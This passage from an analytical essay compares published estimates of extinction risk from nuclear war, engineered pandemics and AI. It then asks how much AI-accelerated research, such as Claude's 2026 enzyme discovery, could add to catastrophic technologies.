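|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | To 2100 | Extinction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 100 years | Extinction or permanent collapse | 0.005% | 0.0001% | 0–10% |
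| Ord, 2020 | To 2120 | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Fodor, 2020 | 100 years | Extinction (pathogens); existential catastrophe (AI) | – | 0.0002% | 0.05% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.55% | 1% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 0.8% | 2% |
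| Tournament experts, 2022 | To 2100 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 8% | 3% | 12% |
| Grilo, 2024 | One year between 2025 and 2050 | Extinction | 0.0000000006% | – | 0.001% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 0.01% | – | – |

Some of these people had little confidence in their own estimates. Fodor asked readers not to take his very seriously, saying he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated in 2019 that failure to align AI with human intentions reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent. Aird quotes him as adding, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." In 2020 another AI researcher, Buck Shlegeris, put the risk from AI at 50 per cent, a thousand times Fodor's figure from the same year.

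### Ord's figures since 2020

Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. He meant these estimates to show the right order of magnitude, and *The Precipice* warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls this caveat "remarkably un-uncertain".

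Even that modest margin of error could reverse the order of AI and pandemics. If the AI estimate is three times too high and the pandemic estimate three times too low, the true risks are 1 in 30 for AI and 1 in 10 for pandemics. Nuclear war would still rank last, because tripling its estimate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 1 in 333, while a third of the pandemic estimate is 1 in 90.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers. He said that none of the risks had moved far compared with how coarsely he had rounded them. A figure rounded to the nearest power of ten can triple before the rounding changes, so the risks could have shifted quite a lot without changing his published estimates.

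In 2024 he thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was about to expire, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it. He had kept his 2020 estimate low partly because nobody knew of a scientific pathway by which existing arsenals could cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

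He found the news on pandemics mixed. Scientists had made several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, much sooner than many experts had expected, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He found the news on AI mixed too. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest companies in the world were now racing one another.

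### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate, and others in existential risk generally. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about such risks would persuade one another if they had months to argue.

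Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for predicting current opinion, which may be wrong.

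The arguments changed few minds. At the end, the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For engineered pathogens, the experts' figure was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Experts may overestimate a danger because people who already think it is serious are more likely to become experts in it. Superforecasters may underestimate it because they earned their reputation on questions where assuming that little will change is usually a good strategy.

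A median also doesn't show how widely people disagree. Grilo reports that 10 of the 161 people who answered the question on nuclear extinction gave a probability of exactly zero. The geometric mean of the odds, another way of combining forecasts, gives very low answers more influence. In 80,000 Hours' figures for nuclear war, switching from the median to this method lowers the experts' estimate from 0.55 to 0.08 per cent, almost as low as the superforecasters' median of 0.07 per cent. The superforecasters' own estimate falls to 0.03 per cent.

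### From a yearly risk to a century

The usual way to estimate the nuclear risk is to multiply the chance of a war by the chance that a war causes extinction. If w is the chance of nuclear war in any one year and e is the chance of extinction if there is a war, then over a century

P(extinction) ≈ [1 − (1 − w)^100] × e

The part in square brackets is the chance of at least one war in 100 years. Multiplying w by 100 gives a good approximation only when w is small. The highest yearly estimate that 80,000 Hours found, 2.21 per cent from a 2005 survey of experts, gives 89 per cent with the formula, while multiplying by 100 gives an impossible 221 per cent. The lowest, 0.28 per cent from the forecasting website Metaculus, gives 24 per cent with the formula. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, because the estimates cover different events, from any nuclear attack to an exchange between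 two countries.

The formula also assumes that the yearly risk, w, is known. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent. Applying the formula to the average, 1.05 per cent, gives a 65 per cent chance of war in a century. But the chance is 10 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and 87 per cent if it is 2 per cent, so the correct answer is the average of those two chances, about 48 per cent. When the yearly risk is uncertain, applying the formula to its average overstates the risk over a long period.

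Most of the disagreement about nuclear extinction is about how likely extinction is once nuclear weapons have killed many people. The tournament's two groups gave similar chances that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2100, with the superforecasters at 33 per cent and the experts at 37 per cent. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by these figures gives a rough chance that deaths on that scale or larger would lead to extinction, about 1 in 480 for the superforecasters and 1 in 67 for the experts.

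Both are higher than one climate scientist's estimate. Luke Oman, a co-author of the 2007 simulation with 150 million tonnes of soot, put the chance that such a winter would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The superforecasters' implied figure is about 20 times the higher of these, even though many of the wars they had in mind would produce far less soot. Their question counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, but this hardly explains the difference. 80,000 Hours thinks most published estimates exaggerate nuclear winter, and puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at 1 in 10,000.

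The highest nuclear estimate has a weak basis. In 2018 the engineer David Denkenberger calculated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29 per cent a year, or 20 per cent by 2100. To estimate the harm a war would do, he relied on a survey sent to 31 researchers. Aird notes that only seven replied, one of whom was Denkenberger.

### Three models of biological risk

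No engineered pathogen has caused a global catastrophe, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated it with three indirect methods and presented the results as rough guesses.

Their simplest model uses the 2008 conference survey's estimate of a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic will cause extinction by 2100. They point out that the answers were highly subjective, that nobody had tested how well the participants' probabilities matched reality, and that the people who chose to answer may not have been typical.

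Another model is based on the risks of research on dangerous viruses. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated that accidents in American laboratories doing such work have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year. It judged deliberate misuse about equally risky, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They assumed that a quarter of the world's relevant research takes place in the United States, so they multiplied by four, which gave a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.016 and 0.8 per cent. They also assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse.

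The 1 in 10,000 is the weakest number in this chain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it "somewhat arbitrary" but very conservative. Changing it to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million would raise or lower the risk a hundredfold. Gryphon's study is little help in estimating it, since the worst pandemic it modelled killed 80 million people.

Their last model extrapolates from past attacks and wars. Small attacks are common and large ones rare, and the numbers roughly follow a power law:

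P(more than x deaths) = x^(−a)

For chemical and biological terrorism, earlier researchers had estimated the exponent a at 0.5, which means that the chance of an attack exceeding a given death toll falls by about a factor of three each time that toll rises tenfold. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or 1 in 71,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of those that killed more than five billion people would lead to extinction. For war, a is 0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assumed that a new war would start every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of the wars that killed that many, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction.

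| Model | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | – | 1 in 50 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 630,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 in 710,000 | 1 in 7,100 |
| Power law, war | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest estimate is more than 12,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard every estimate except the survey's as conservative, because past data leave out technology that could give many more people access to advanced biological weapons, which they consider the main source of future risk.

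One assumption inflates the terrorism estimate. The formula describes attacks that kill at least one person, but the rate of one attack a year includes hoaxes and failed attacks. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents behind that rate, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would lower the estimate about fortyfold, to roughly 1 in 300,000 per century.

A power law also has no upper limit. Grilo points out that it makes the step from 80 million deaths to extinction exactly as likely as the step from extinction to 800 billion deaths, a hundred times the number of people alive. He concludes that the true probability must eventually fall faster than a power law predicts. That is reasonable for wars and bombs, where each extra death takes some effort, but less obvious for a contagious disease, which one attack could spread to billions of people.

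### Six in a trillion

Grilo puts the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.9 × 10^−12 per year, or roughly one in 1.7 billion over a century. Ord's estimate for a century is about one in 1,000, which is 1.7 million times higher, though it also covers existential catastrophes short of extinction.

Grilo combined two estimates. One is specific to nuclear war and multiplies three numbers:

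0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 = 5.5 × 10^−10

Grilo estimates a 1.31 per cent chance each year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, which he derived from a Metaculus forecast of 29 per cent before 2050. He then simulated a million possible wars, varying the number of explosions, the share that hit cities and the amount of soot. From these he estimated a 4.22 per cent chance that such a war would put about 84 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, enough to ruin so many harvests that the world couldn't feed everyone even if people shared all the food equally. He puts the chance that everyone then dies at one in a million.

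His other estimate comes from the history of war. He took the share of the world's population killed by conflict in each year from 1400 to 2000 and kept only the worst years. He then fitted curves to them and extended each curve to the point where one year of conflict kills everybody. A power law fitted to the 33 worst years, each of which killed at least 0.395 per cent of humanity, gives a yearly chance of extinction of 1.7 × 10^−10. Fitting it to fewer and deadlier years gives a still lower number, because the very worst years are rarer than one would expect from the milder ones. After trying 111 models, he settled on a yearly chance of 6.4 × 10^−14.

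Grilo's final answer is the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product. But under the laws of probability, someone who gives each model an even chance of being right should take the ordinary average, which is 2.8 × 10^−10, or 47 times his answer.

The one-in-a-million figure is also hard to defend. Grilo chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in a given year is about one in a million. But that is the risk in an ordinary year, and he applied it to a world without enough food for everyone. He replies that people normally have many more ways to protect themselves than other animals do, so such a famine would put them in roughly the position of a typical wild mammal. Oman's figures for a more severe winter are 10 to 100 times higher.

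The earlier warning about flawed arguments applies here too, because a less optimistic model can largely determine the combined estimate even when given little weight. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century is about 1 in 100,000 a year. Someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise accepts Grilo's estimate, should put the yearly risk at about 1 in 10 million, which is 17,000 times Grilo's figure. To stay within double his figure, they would have to give Ord's less than one chance in 1.7 million. Grilo answers that a model's predictions affect how much weight it deserves, and that the history of war counts heavily against high predictions. Dismissing Ord's estimate so completely would still take extraordinary confidence, though Grilo is right that nobody has to take every high estimate seriously.

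### What a fitted curve can miss

In an online exchange, Grilo compared extinction through war to a person growing taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Observation has not ruled out such a person, he argued, but the record of human heights shows that the chance is negligible. His critic replied that our certainty comes from physical limits rather than from the record. Bones would break, there would not be enough food, and nobody can breathe in space. We know of no similar physical limit that would stop a war from killing everyone.

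Heights also show how badly a fitted curve can fail for extreme values. Suppose men average 172 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 8. If heights followed a normal distribution exactly, about one man in 10^18 would reach 242 centimetres, and almost certainly no man would ever have been that tall. At least 33 people have been. Most had a disorder that made their bodies produce too much growth hormone, so their height had a different cause from the ordinary variation the curve describes.

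Grilo replies that he avoided that mistake by fitting his curves only to the worst years, which is like studying only the tallest people. This works for heights because the data already include the giants, but the record of wars may not include the equivalent of a giant. People had nuclear weapons in 56 of the 601 years from 1400 to 2000, and used them in war in one. Thirty-three data points are also too few to distinguish a power law from curves that differ greatly from it far beyond the data. Grilo's analysis is good evidence that wars like those fought so far would not cause extinction, but much weaker evidence about a war with engineered pathogens or much larger nuclear arsenals.

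Other critics accept that direct extinction is very unlikely but say Grilo is measuring the wrong thing, because a nuclear war could also lead to permanent tyranny or to other dangerous weapons. Grilo doubts this matters much, and has said he wouldn't be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war leads to a permanent AI-backed regime this century were below one in 100 million. Yet even one in 100 million is 17 times his figure for direct extinction over a century. On his numbers, the indirect danger could easily be larger than the direct one.

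80,000 Hours guesses that these indirect effects are no more likely than the direct ones to cause an existential catastrophe. If so, including them would at most double the total estimated risk.

### Is 1 in 30 too high for engineered pandemics?

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects to Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of biological existential catastrophe. He goes through the relevant chapter of *The Precipice* and finds no argument leading from its facts to that figure.

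Ord describes pathogens escaping from laboratories and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for viruses that could cause a pandemic like that of 1918. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks a repeat of 1918 would be an existential catastrophe. Ord also describes the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme but leaves out its poor results. Thorstad quotes an expert who judged that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord suggests that governments might build a doomsday pathogen as a deterrent, and Thorstad asks why they would want one when nuclear weapons are so much easier to aim.

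Ord's last argument is that as biotechnology spreads, the people able to cause a pandemic will eventually include someone who wants to. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, which he says sought the destruction of humanity. Thorstad says this is false. The group's early prophecy supports him, because it said that the group's own followers would survive, although a group that wants to kill almost everyone would still be dangerous. Thorstad's stronger point is that Ord needs to show that biotechnology will give people with this motive the means to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas at this point in the book Ord asks what would happen if it did. Thorstad adds that most specialists in biosecurity and public health are sceptical of such scenarios.

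Thorstad makes the same complaint about Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and doubts that even 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include one existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that the 10,000 cases should be different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. The commenter also objected to judging the risk up to 2100 by what amateur biologists can do today, since nobody can have evidence now that the biology of 2085 will or won't be dangerous.

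Both replies have some force, but neither supplies the missing argument. Thorstad has shown that readers should not treat 1 in 30 as the result of a calculation, but not that the risk is tiny, and he offers no figure of his own. Of the biological estimates above, only the conference survey comes close to Ord's number, and it is also a collection of judgements. The others are at least 200 times lower, but they leave out the future technology that worries Ord most. Whether Ord's figure or the lower ones are closer to the truth depends on how dangerous future engineered organisms will be, and the chapter on known unknowns explained why ignorance about that is not evidence either way.

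### A rough ranking

The estimates are more useful for comparing the dangers than for judging how likely each one is. Ord, the conference participants and both groups in the tournament all thought AI was more likely than nuclear war or engineered pathogens to cause extinction or an existential catastrophe. Ord, the conference participants and the tournament's experts ranked engineered pathogens second, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause such an outcome.

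The ranking changes with the severity of the outcome. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. They thought nuclear war was more than 50 times as likely to do that as to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, but for AI the ratio was only about five. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that a nuclear war kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 1 in 10, a thousand times its figure for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. It therefore estimates a typical person's chance of dying in a nuclear war at around 1 per cent. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a global catastrophe has good reason to worry about nuclear weapons even if Grilo is right about extinction.

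Some decisions do not require a precise estimate of the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a programme to bring the world's health systems up to minimum international standards, at a cost of about $250 billion over a century. They assumed it would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 per cent but the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent. In every model, preventing extinction was still at least 100 times more cost-effective than preventing those deaths, because they counted the lives of future generations.

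Other decisions do depend on the number. If policymakers largely ignore distant generations, the same programme is worth its cost as protection against extinction only if the risk is above about 1 in 10,000 a year. Ord's 1 in 30 is about 1 in 3,000 a year, which is above that threshold. The tournament experts' 1 per cent by 2100 is about 1 in 7,800 a year, only just above it. The superforecasters' 0.01 per cent is about 1 in 780,000 a year, far below it. These forecasts therefore give a government no clear answer on whether to pay for the programme on these grounds.

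### Agreement without a track record

Similar estimates from several people are good evidence only if those people worked independently and have been right about such things before. The people who made these estimates meet at the same conferences and read the same books. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the 2008 survey as one of their models, and their highest figure comes from it, so treating that figure and the survey as two sources counts the same answers twice.

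People who estimate the risk of human extinction have no track record on this kind of question. We trust a weather forecaster who says there is a 10 per cent chance of rain because we can look back at hundreds of such forecasts and check that it rained about a tenth of the time. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 1,000 a century and another puts it at 1 in a million. The first gives humanity a 0.999 probability of surviving the century and the second gives it 0.999999, so if we do survive, we will have almost no reason to prefer either estimate.

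Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve sooner, and the tournament included some. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035. The median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems did it in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. This gives some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger from AI, but only a limited one, because a system can be very good at mathematics without being dangerous.

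In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the experts and superforecasters on the questions that had been settled by then and found them about equally accurate overall. It also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on those questions and how high they put the long-term risks, so the results gave no reason to prefer the experts' 6 per cent chance of extinction to the superforecasters' 1 per cent.

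## Does what humans achieved unaided show what AI could do?

Without AI, physicists built the atomic bomb and biologists learned to alter and synthesise viruses. Ordinary research can therefore find technologies that can kill millions. Some writers infer that AI systems better at research than people would find more of them, and sooner. They may be right, but these two cases are weak evidence of how much AI would add.

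### The argument in four steps

1. Using only human understanding, people learned to make nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens within a few decades of the science behind them.
2. The same knowledge brings both benefits and weapons.
3. AI systems that outdo human researchers would extend this knowledge faster than people have, and put it within reach of more people.
4. So AI could raise the risk of catastrophe even if every AI system only ever obeyed people.

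History supports the first step. Scientists built the first atomic bomb about 20 years after modern quantum mechanics emerged, and created the lethal mousepox virus about 30 years after genetic engineering began.

For the second step, Nielsen uses the example of quantum mechanics, which led to much of modern medicine, materials and computing as well as to nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have learned only the good parts. His argument is convincing for a theory as general as quantum mechanics, but less so for particular inventions. Chemists can make drugs from mirror-image molecules without anyone building a mirror bacterium. Somebody still has to decide to turn an understanding of nature into a weapon and then do the work.

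The third step concerns artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) assumes that such systems exist and can also act in the physical world. He excludes the chatbots of the time. He argues that once one such mind exists, its owners could run a million copies, each a thousand times faster. The copies would do the thinking of a billion researchers, about a hundred times as many as the world has.

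The step Nielsen cares about most is the last one, that the danger of AI comes from the power it confers, whoever uses it. Many people who worry about AI fear instead that it will escape human control, and many who find this implausible conclude that there is no danger. He thinks both groups focus on the wrong question. He accepts a sceptic's remark that his real worry is the destructive use of human ingenuity, and that this is "not about ASI specifically". He thinks AI matters because it might quickly uncover dangers that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found.

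AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and two other researchers, lists several ways AI could increase the danger from destructive technology. AI could bring forward weapons that people would have invented anyway. It could give small groups destructive power before others had a defence. It could replace the large staff that destructive projects have needed until now. More powerful technology could also cause worse accidents.

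Grace and her co-authors note that most of these arguments identify an effect without showing how large it is. Microscopes and electronic computers also sped up research, and it isn't clear that AI will be worse. Without an estimate of the effect's size, the argument would count equally against those earlier tools.

### The persuasion paradox

Anyone who tries to make the argument concrete runs into what Nielsen calls a persuasion paradox. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, the route doesn't require superhuman intelligence, and a sceptic can say that the danger comes from people, not AI. If the route does require superhuman intelligence, nobody can describe it yet, and the sceptic can dismiss the warning as vague.

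Nielsen describes two other related paradoxes. A detailed, convincing route to catastrophe might help somebody to cause it, so responsible people will leave out the details. And a strong enough warning may lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. He points out that all three paradoxes make it hard to argue well on either side, whether or not the danger is real. The vagueness of most warnings about AI is therefore not evidence that the danger is real or that it is small.

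Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are both routes to catastrophe that people can describe, but the invention of the bomb doesn't show how much AI could add to human discovery. The physicists of 1945 had no AI, so they would have built the bomb whether AI will eventually multiply human discovery a hundredfold or add almost nothing. The bomb is good evidence that such weapons are physically possible, which nobody could have been sure of in 1900.

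The paradox is narrower than it first appears, because finding a solution can be much harder than understanding or using it. The mathematician Frank Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors of 2^67 − 1, which he presented in 1903. Anyone can check them with pencil and paper in a few minutes. Nielsen notes that many design problems are like this. An AI system might find a weapon that people would never have thought of but could easily understand and build once they saw it. The paradox only prevents anyone from giving an example in advance. Once people had seen the design, controlling the AI would be little help, because they could pass the discovery on without it.

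Better evidence about AI would come from measuring how much it speeds up research and whether it finds things that people have missed.

### Can intelligence replace experiments?

Scientists often object that a brilliant mind still has to do experiments. Nielsen agrees, and criticises earlier writers who imagined a superintelligence discovering everything just by thinking. He describes three barriers to discovery. Some problems may be too hard even for a superintelligence. Others take resources as well as intelligence, as when physicists had to build an enormous particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson. The third barrier is the need for experiments. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that human cells use DNA, because that is an accident of evolutionary history and has to be discovered by observation.

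Thinking achieves much more where people already have an accurate theory. Mathematicians and computer scientists invented public-key cryptography without running laboratory experiments. It lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Nielsen expects superintelligent systems to find many new phenomena implicit in existing theories.

Building an atomic bomb and engineering a pathogen are hard for different reasons. In the 1940s physicists could calculate a great deal about a bomb before they built one, but they still needed factories to make the plutonium and enriched uranium. A superintelligent designer in 1942 would have needed those factories too, although it might have found a cheaper way to run them. Materials are a much smaller obstacle for a pathogen. Engineering one is hard because no theory reliably predicts how a new virus will behave in people, and the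 mousepox team was surprised by a virus it had made.

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts of a project matter. Suppose thinking and analysis take up a share p of the time, AI does them s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The shares below are illustrative.

| Share of time spent thinking and analysing | Speed-up if AI does this 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
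|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

If laboratory work takes 40 per cent of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 2.5 times faster. But AI could also reduce the laboratory work by predicting which experiments are worth doing. If it halved that work, the project could be up to 5 times faster.

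The need for experiments therefore limits how fast AI could make discoveries, but doesn't prevent them. Even a modest speed-up could matter, since research that goes 2.5 times faster would fit a century of progress into 40 years.

### What AI has added to biology so far

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search through 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. About 950 agents, copies of Claude that plan and carry out tasks, spent 21 hours on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found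 more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that the company says would take an expert weeks or months.

One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside one of the genes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction".

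The work was fast because many agents did it at once. If all 950 agents worked the whole time, they put in about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. An expert who took three months would work about 500 hours, though probably on far fewer sequences. Human researchers could never have hired 950 assistants for one day, so being able to run that many agents is a real advantage, but it isn't evidence of superhuman insight.

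Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same systems for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said the team had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude while using it for their work. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field already knew of these systems.

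Mestre accepts that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the company's account suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says four of the six people who wrote the paper are senior molecular biologists.

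If Mestre is right that his team came first, Claude quickly found something that a few specialists already had. That would support the claim that AI speeds up discovery, but not the claim that it finds what people would miss. His work is also an imperfect example of unaided human capability. He came across the enzymes in 2022, before Anthropic released Claude, but he had been using Claude for years by the time of the dispute.

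Nobody yet knows what the system does, and human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments. The agents also relied on data from an experiment other researchers did in 2022, which showed that infected bacteria make large amounts of the repeated RNA. The history of CRISPR suggests how much work may remain. Japanese scientists reported its repeats in 1987, and researchers turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012. A 21-hour search would have shortened only the first step of those 25 years, although some of the delay occurred because few people were interested.

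Another company report shows more clearly how AI can reduce the number of experiments needed without replacing them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human help after the first instructions. Overall, more than 20 per cent of the designs worked, but the rate varied from 90 per cent for some targets to zero for others. A laboratory still has to make and test the designs, but at a success rate of 20 per cent, testing ten gives it an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the company published the figures itself, though two outside laboratories did the testing.

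This fits Nielsen's account of the barriers. AI has been most useful where the data already exist and someone can easily check an answer. In mathematics, which needs no experiments, OpenAI claimed in 2026 to have solved a famous problem. A mathematician who had been using its AI on the same problem raised a similar complaint about credit. In biology, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told reporters that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes a modest aim for agents, which is to take over slow analysis and coordination so that people can make the discoveries. None of these reports measured how much sooner a finished technology arrived.

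### Would defences keep up?

AI would help defenders as well as attackers. Grace and her co-authors give this as the main counterargument to the idea that faster discovery is dangerous, and Nielsen calls a version of it the best sceptical response. People have usually allowed new technologies and dealt with the problems as they appeared. They were slow to act on leaded petrol and climate change, but he thinks they handled thousands of other innovations well enough.

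If AI sped up everything equally, the world might even become safer. Suppose a new weapon appears every 20 years and a defence against it takes another ten, four for research and six for manufacturing, distribution and persuading people to use it. The table shows what happens if AI makes either the whole process or only the research ten times faster.

| | A new weapon appears every | Its defence takes | Weapons without a defence, on average |
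|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 years | 10 years | 0.5 |
| Everything 10 times faster | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 |
| Only research 10 times faster | 2 years | 6.4 years | 3.2 |

In the second row, each weapon is dangerous for one year instead of ten, so the same inventions put people in less danger overall. In the last row, people are usually waiting for three defences at once.

The last row is closer to what happened with COVID-19. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, so a perfect designer would have saved at most two of the 586 days before vaccines reached a billion people. AI might shorten trials and improve factories, but it would have less effect on how quickly people agree to be vaccinated. The row assumes weapons arrive as fast as research does, which is more realistic for a pathogen that spreads by itself than for a nuclear weapon,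 which needs factories.

Nielsen replies that nothing guarantees a balance between attack and defence, and that institutions may not adapt in time. He adds that a sceptic could answer that someone in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet people developed the rule of law and democracy instead. But that took thousands of years, so the example is reassuring only if governments have enough time to adapt to AI.

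### What if there is nothing to find?

There may be no cheap, simple way to destroy civilisation, in which case no AI could discover one. Nielsen separates the question of whether the laws of physics allow such a thing from the question of whether a superintelligence could find it. People who think others exaggerate the powers of AI can still consider the first question.

He gives one example of life transforming the planet. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a new form of photosynthesis and released oxygen, which probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth. The bacteria did this by multiplying, without any concentrated source of energy. But the process was very slow, and evolution produced it only after more than a billion years of life, so it is weak evidence that anyone could design something that works quickly and with few resources.

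Nielsen is less certain about the second question than his conclusion might suggest. He accepts that even a superintelligence would know far less than everything, and that it might speed up science enormously without finding such dangers. He says his fear that it would find them soon is an intuition.

The two human achievements are slight evidence against his view. After a century of modern physics and 50 years of genetic engineering, the most dangerous technologies people have developed still require scarce material or unusual skill. But AI could be dangerous even if it discovered only expensive weapons. Hydrogen bombs were extremely expensive, and governments still built thousands of them. An AI that helped a government invent another weapon of that kind would raise the risk, even if no terrorist could afford it.

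### Who would use it?

Few people want to destroy the world, and Nielsen accepts that watching them would be a reasonable policy if they were the only danger. But he argues that many more people want power over others, and that competition could push them towards increasingly dangerous weapons. The nuclear arms race supports his argument. The governments that had built up 65,000 weapons by 1985 were each trying to avoid falling behind, not to cause extinction.

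AI Impacts suggests that AI might remove a protection against people who want mass destruction. Large projects have always needed many workers, and most people would refuse to help with mass murder or would try to stop it. Vladimir Pasechnik, for example, told Britain about the Soviet biological weapons programme. If AI did most of the work, fewer people could refuse.

But that programme stayed secret for years despite its huge staff, so this protection is weak against a government. A private group can't silence or deceive so many workers. Most members of Aum Shinrikyo knew nothing about its weapons. The few trusted followers lacked competence, which Nielsen fears AI would supply.

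AI developers can train their systems to refuse such work, as most people would. Nielsen doubts this will last. Armed forces and open-source groups will have their own views on what an AI should refuse, and the techniques that make a system safe can also make it less safe. An attacker needs only one capable system that will help. But if the most capable systems refuse, the attacker will have to use a weaker one than the defenders have.

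## How much does AI add to what people could already do?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, help novices answer difficult biology questions much better than internet searches do. They have made less difference in the laboratory, where the only large trial found no clear increase in the number of novices who finished a set of practical tasks. That trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar one using the more capable models of 2026.

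### Compared with what?

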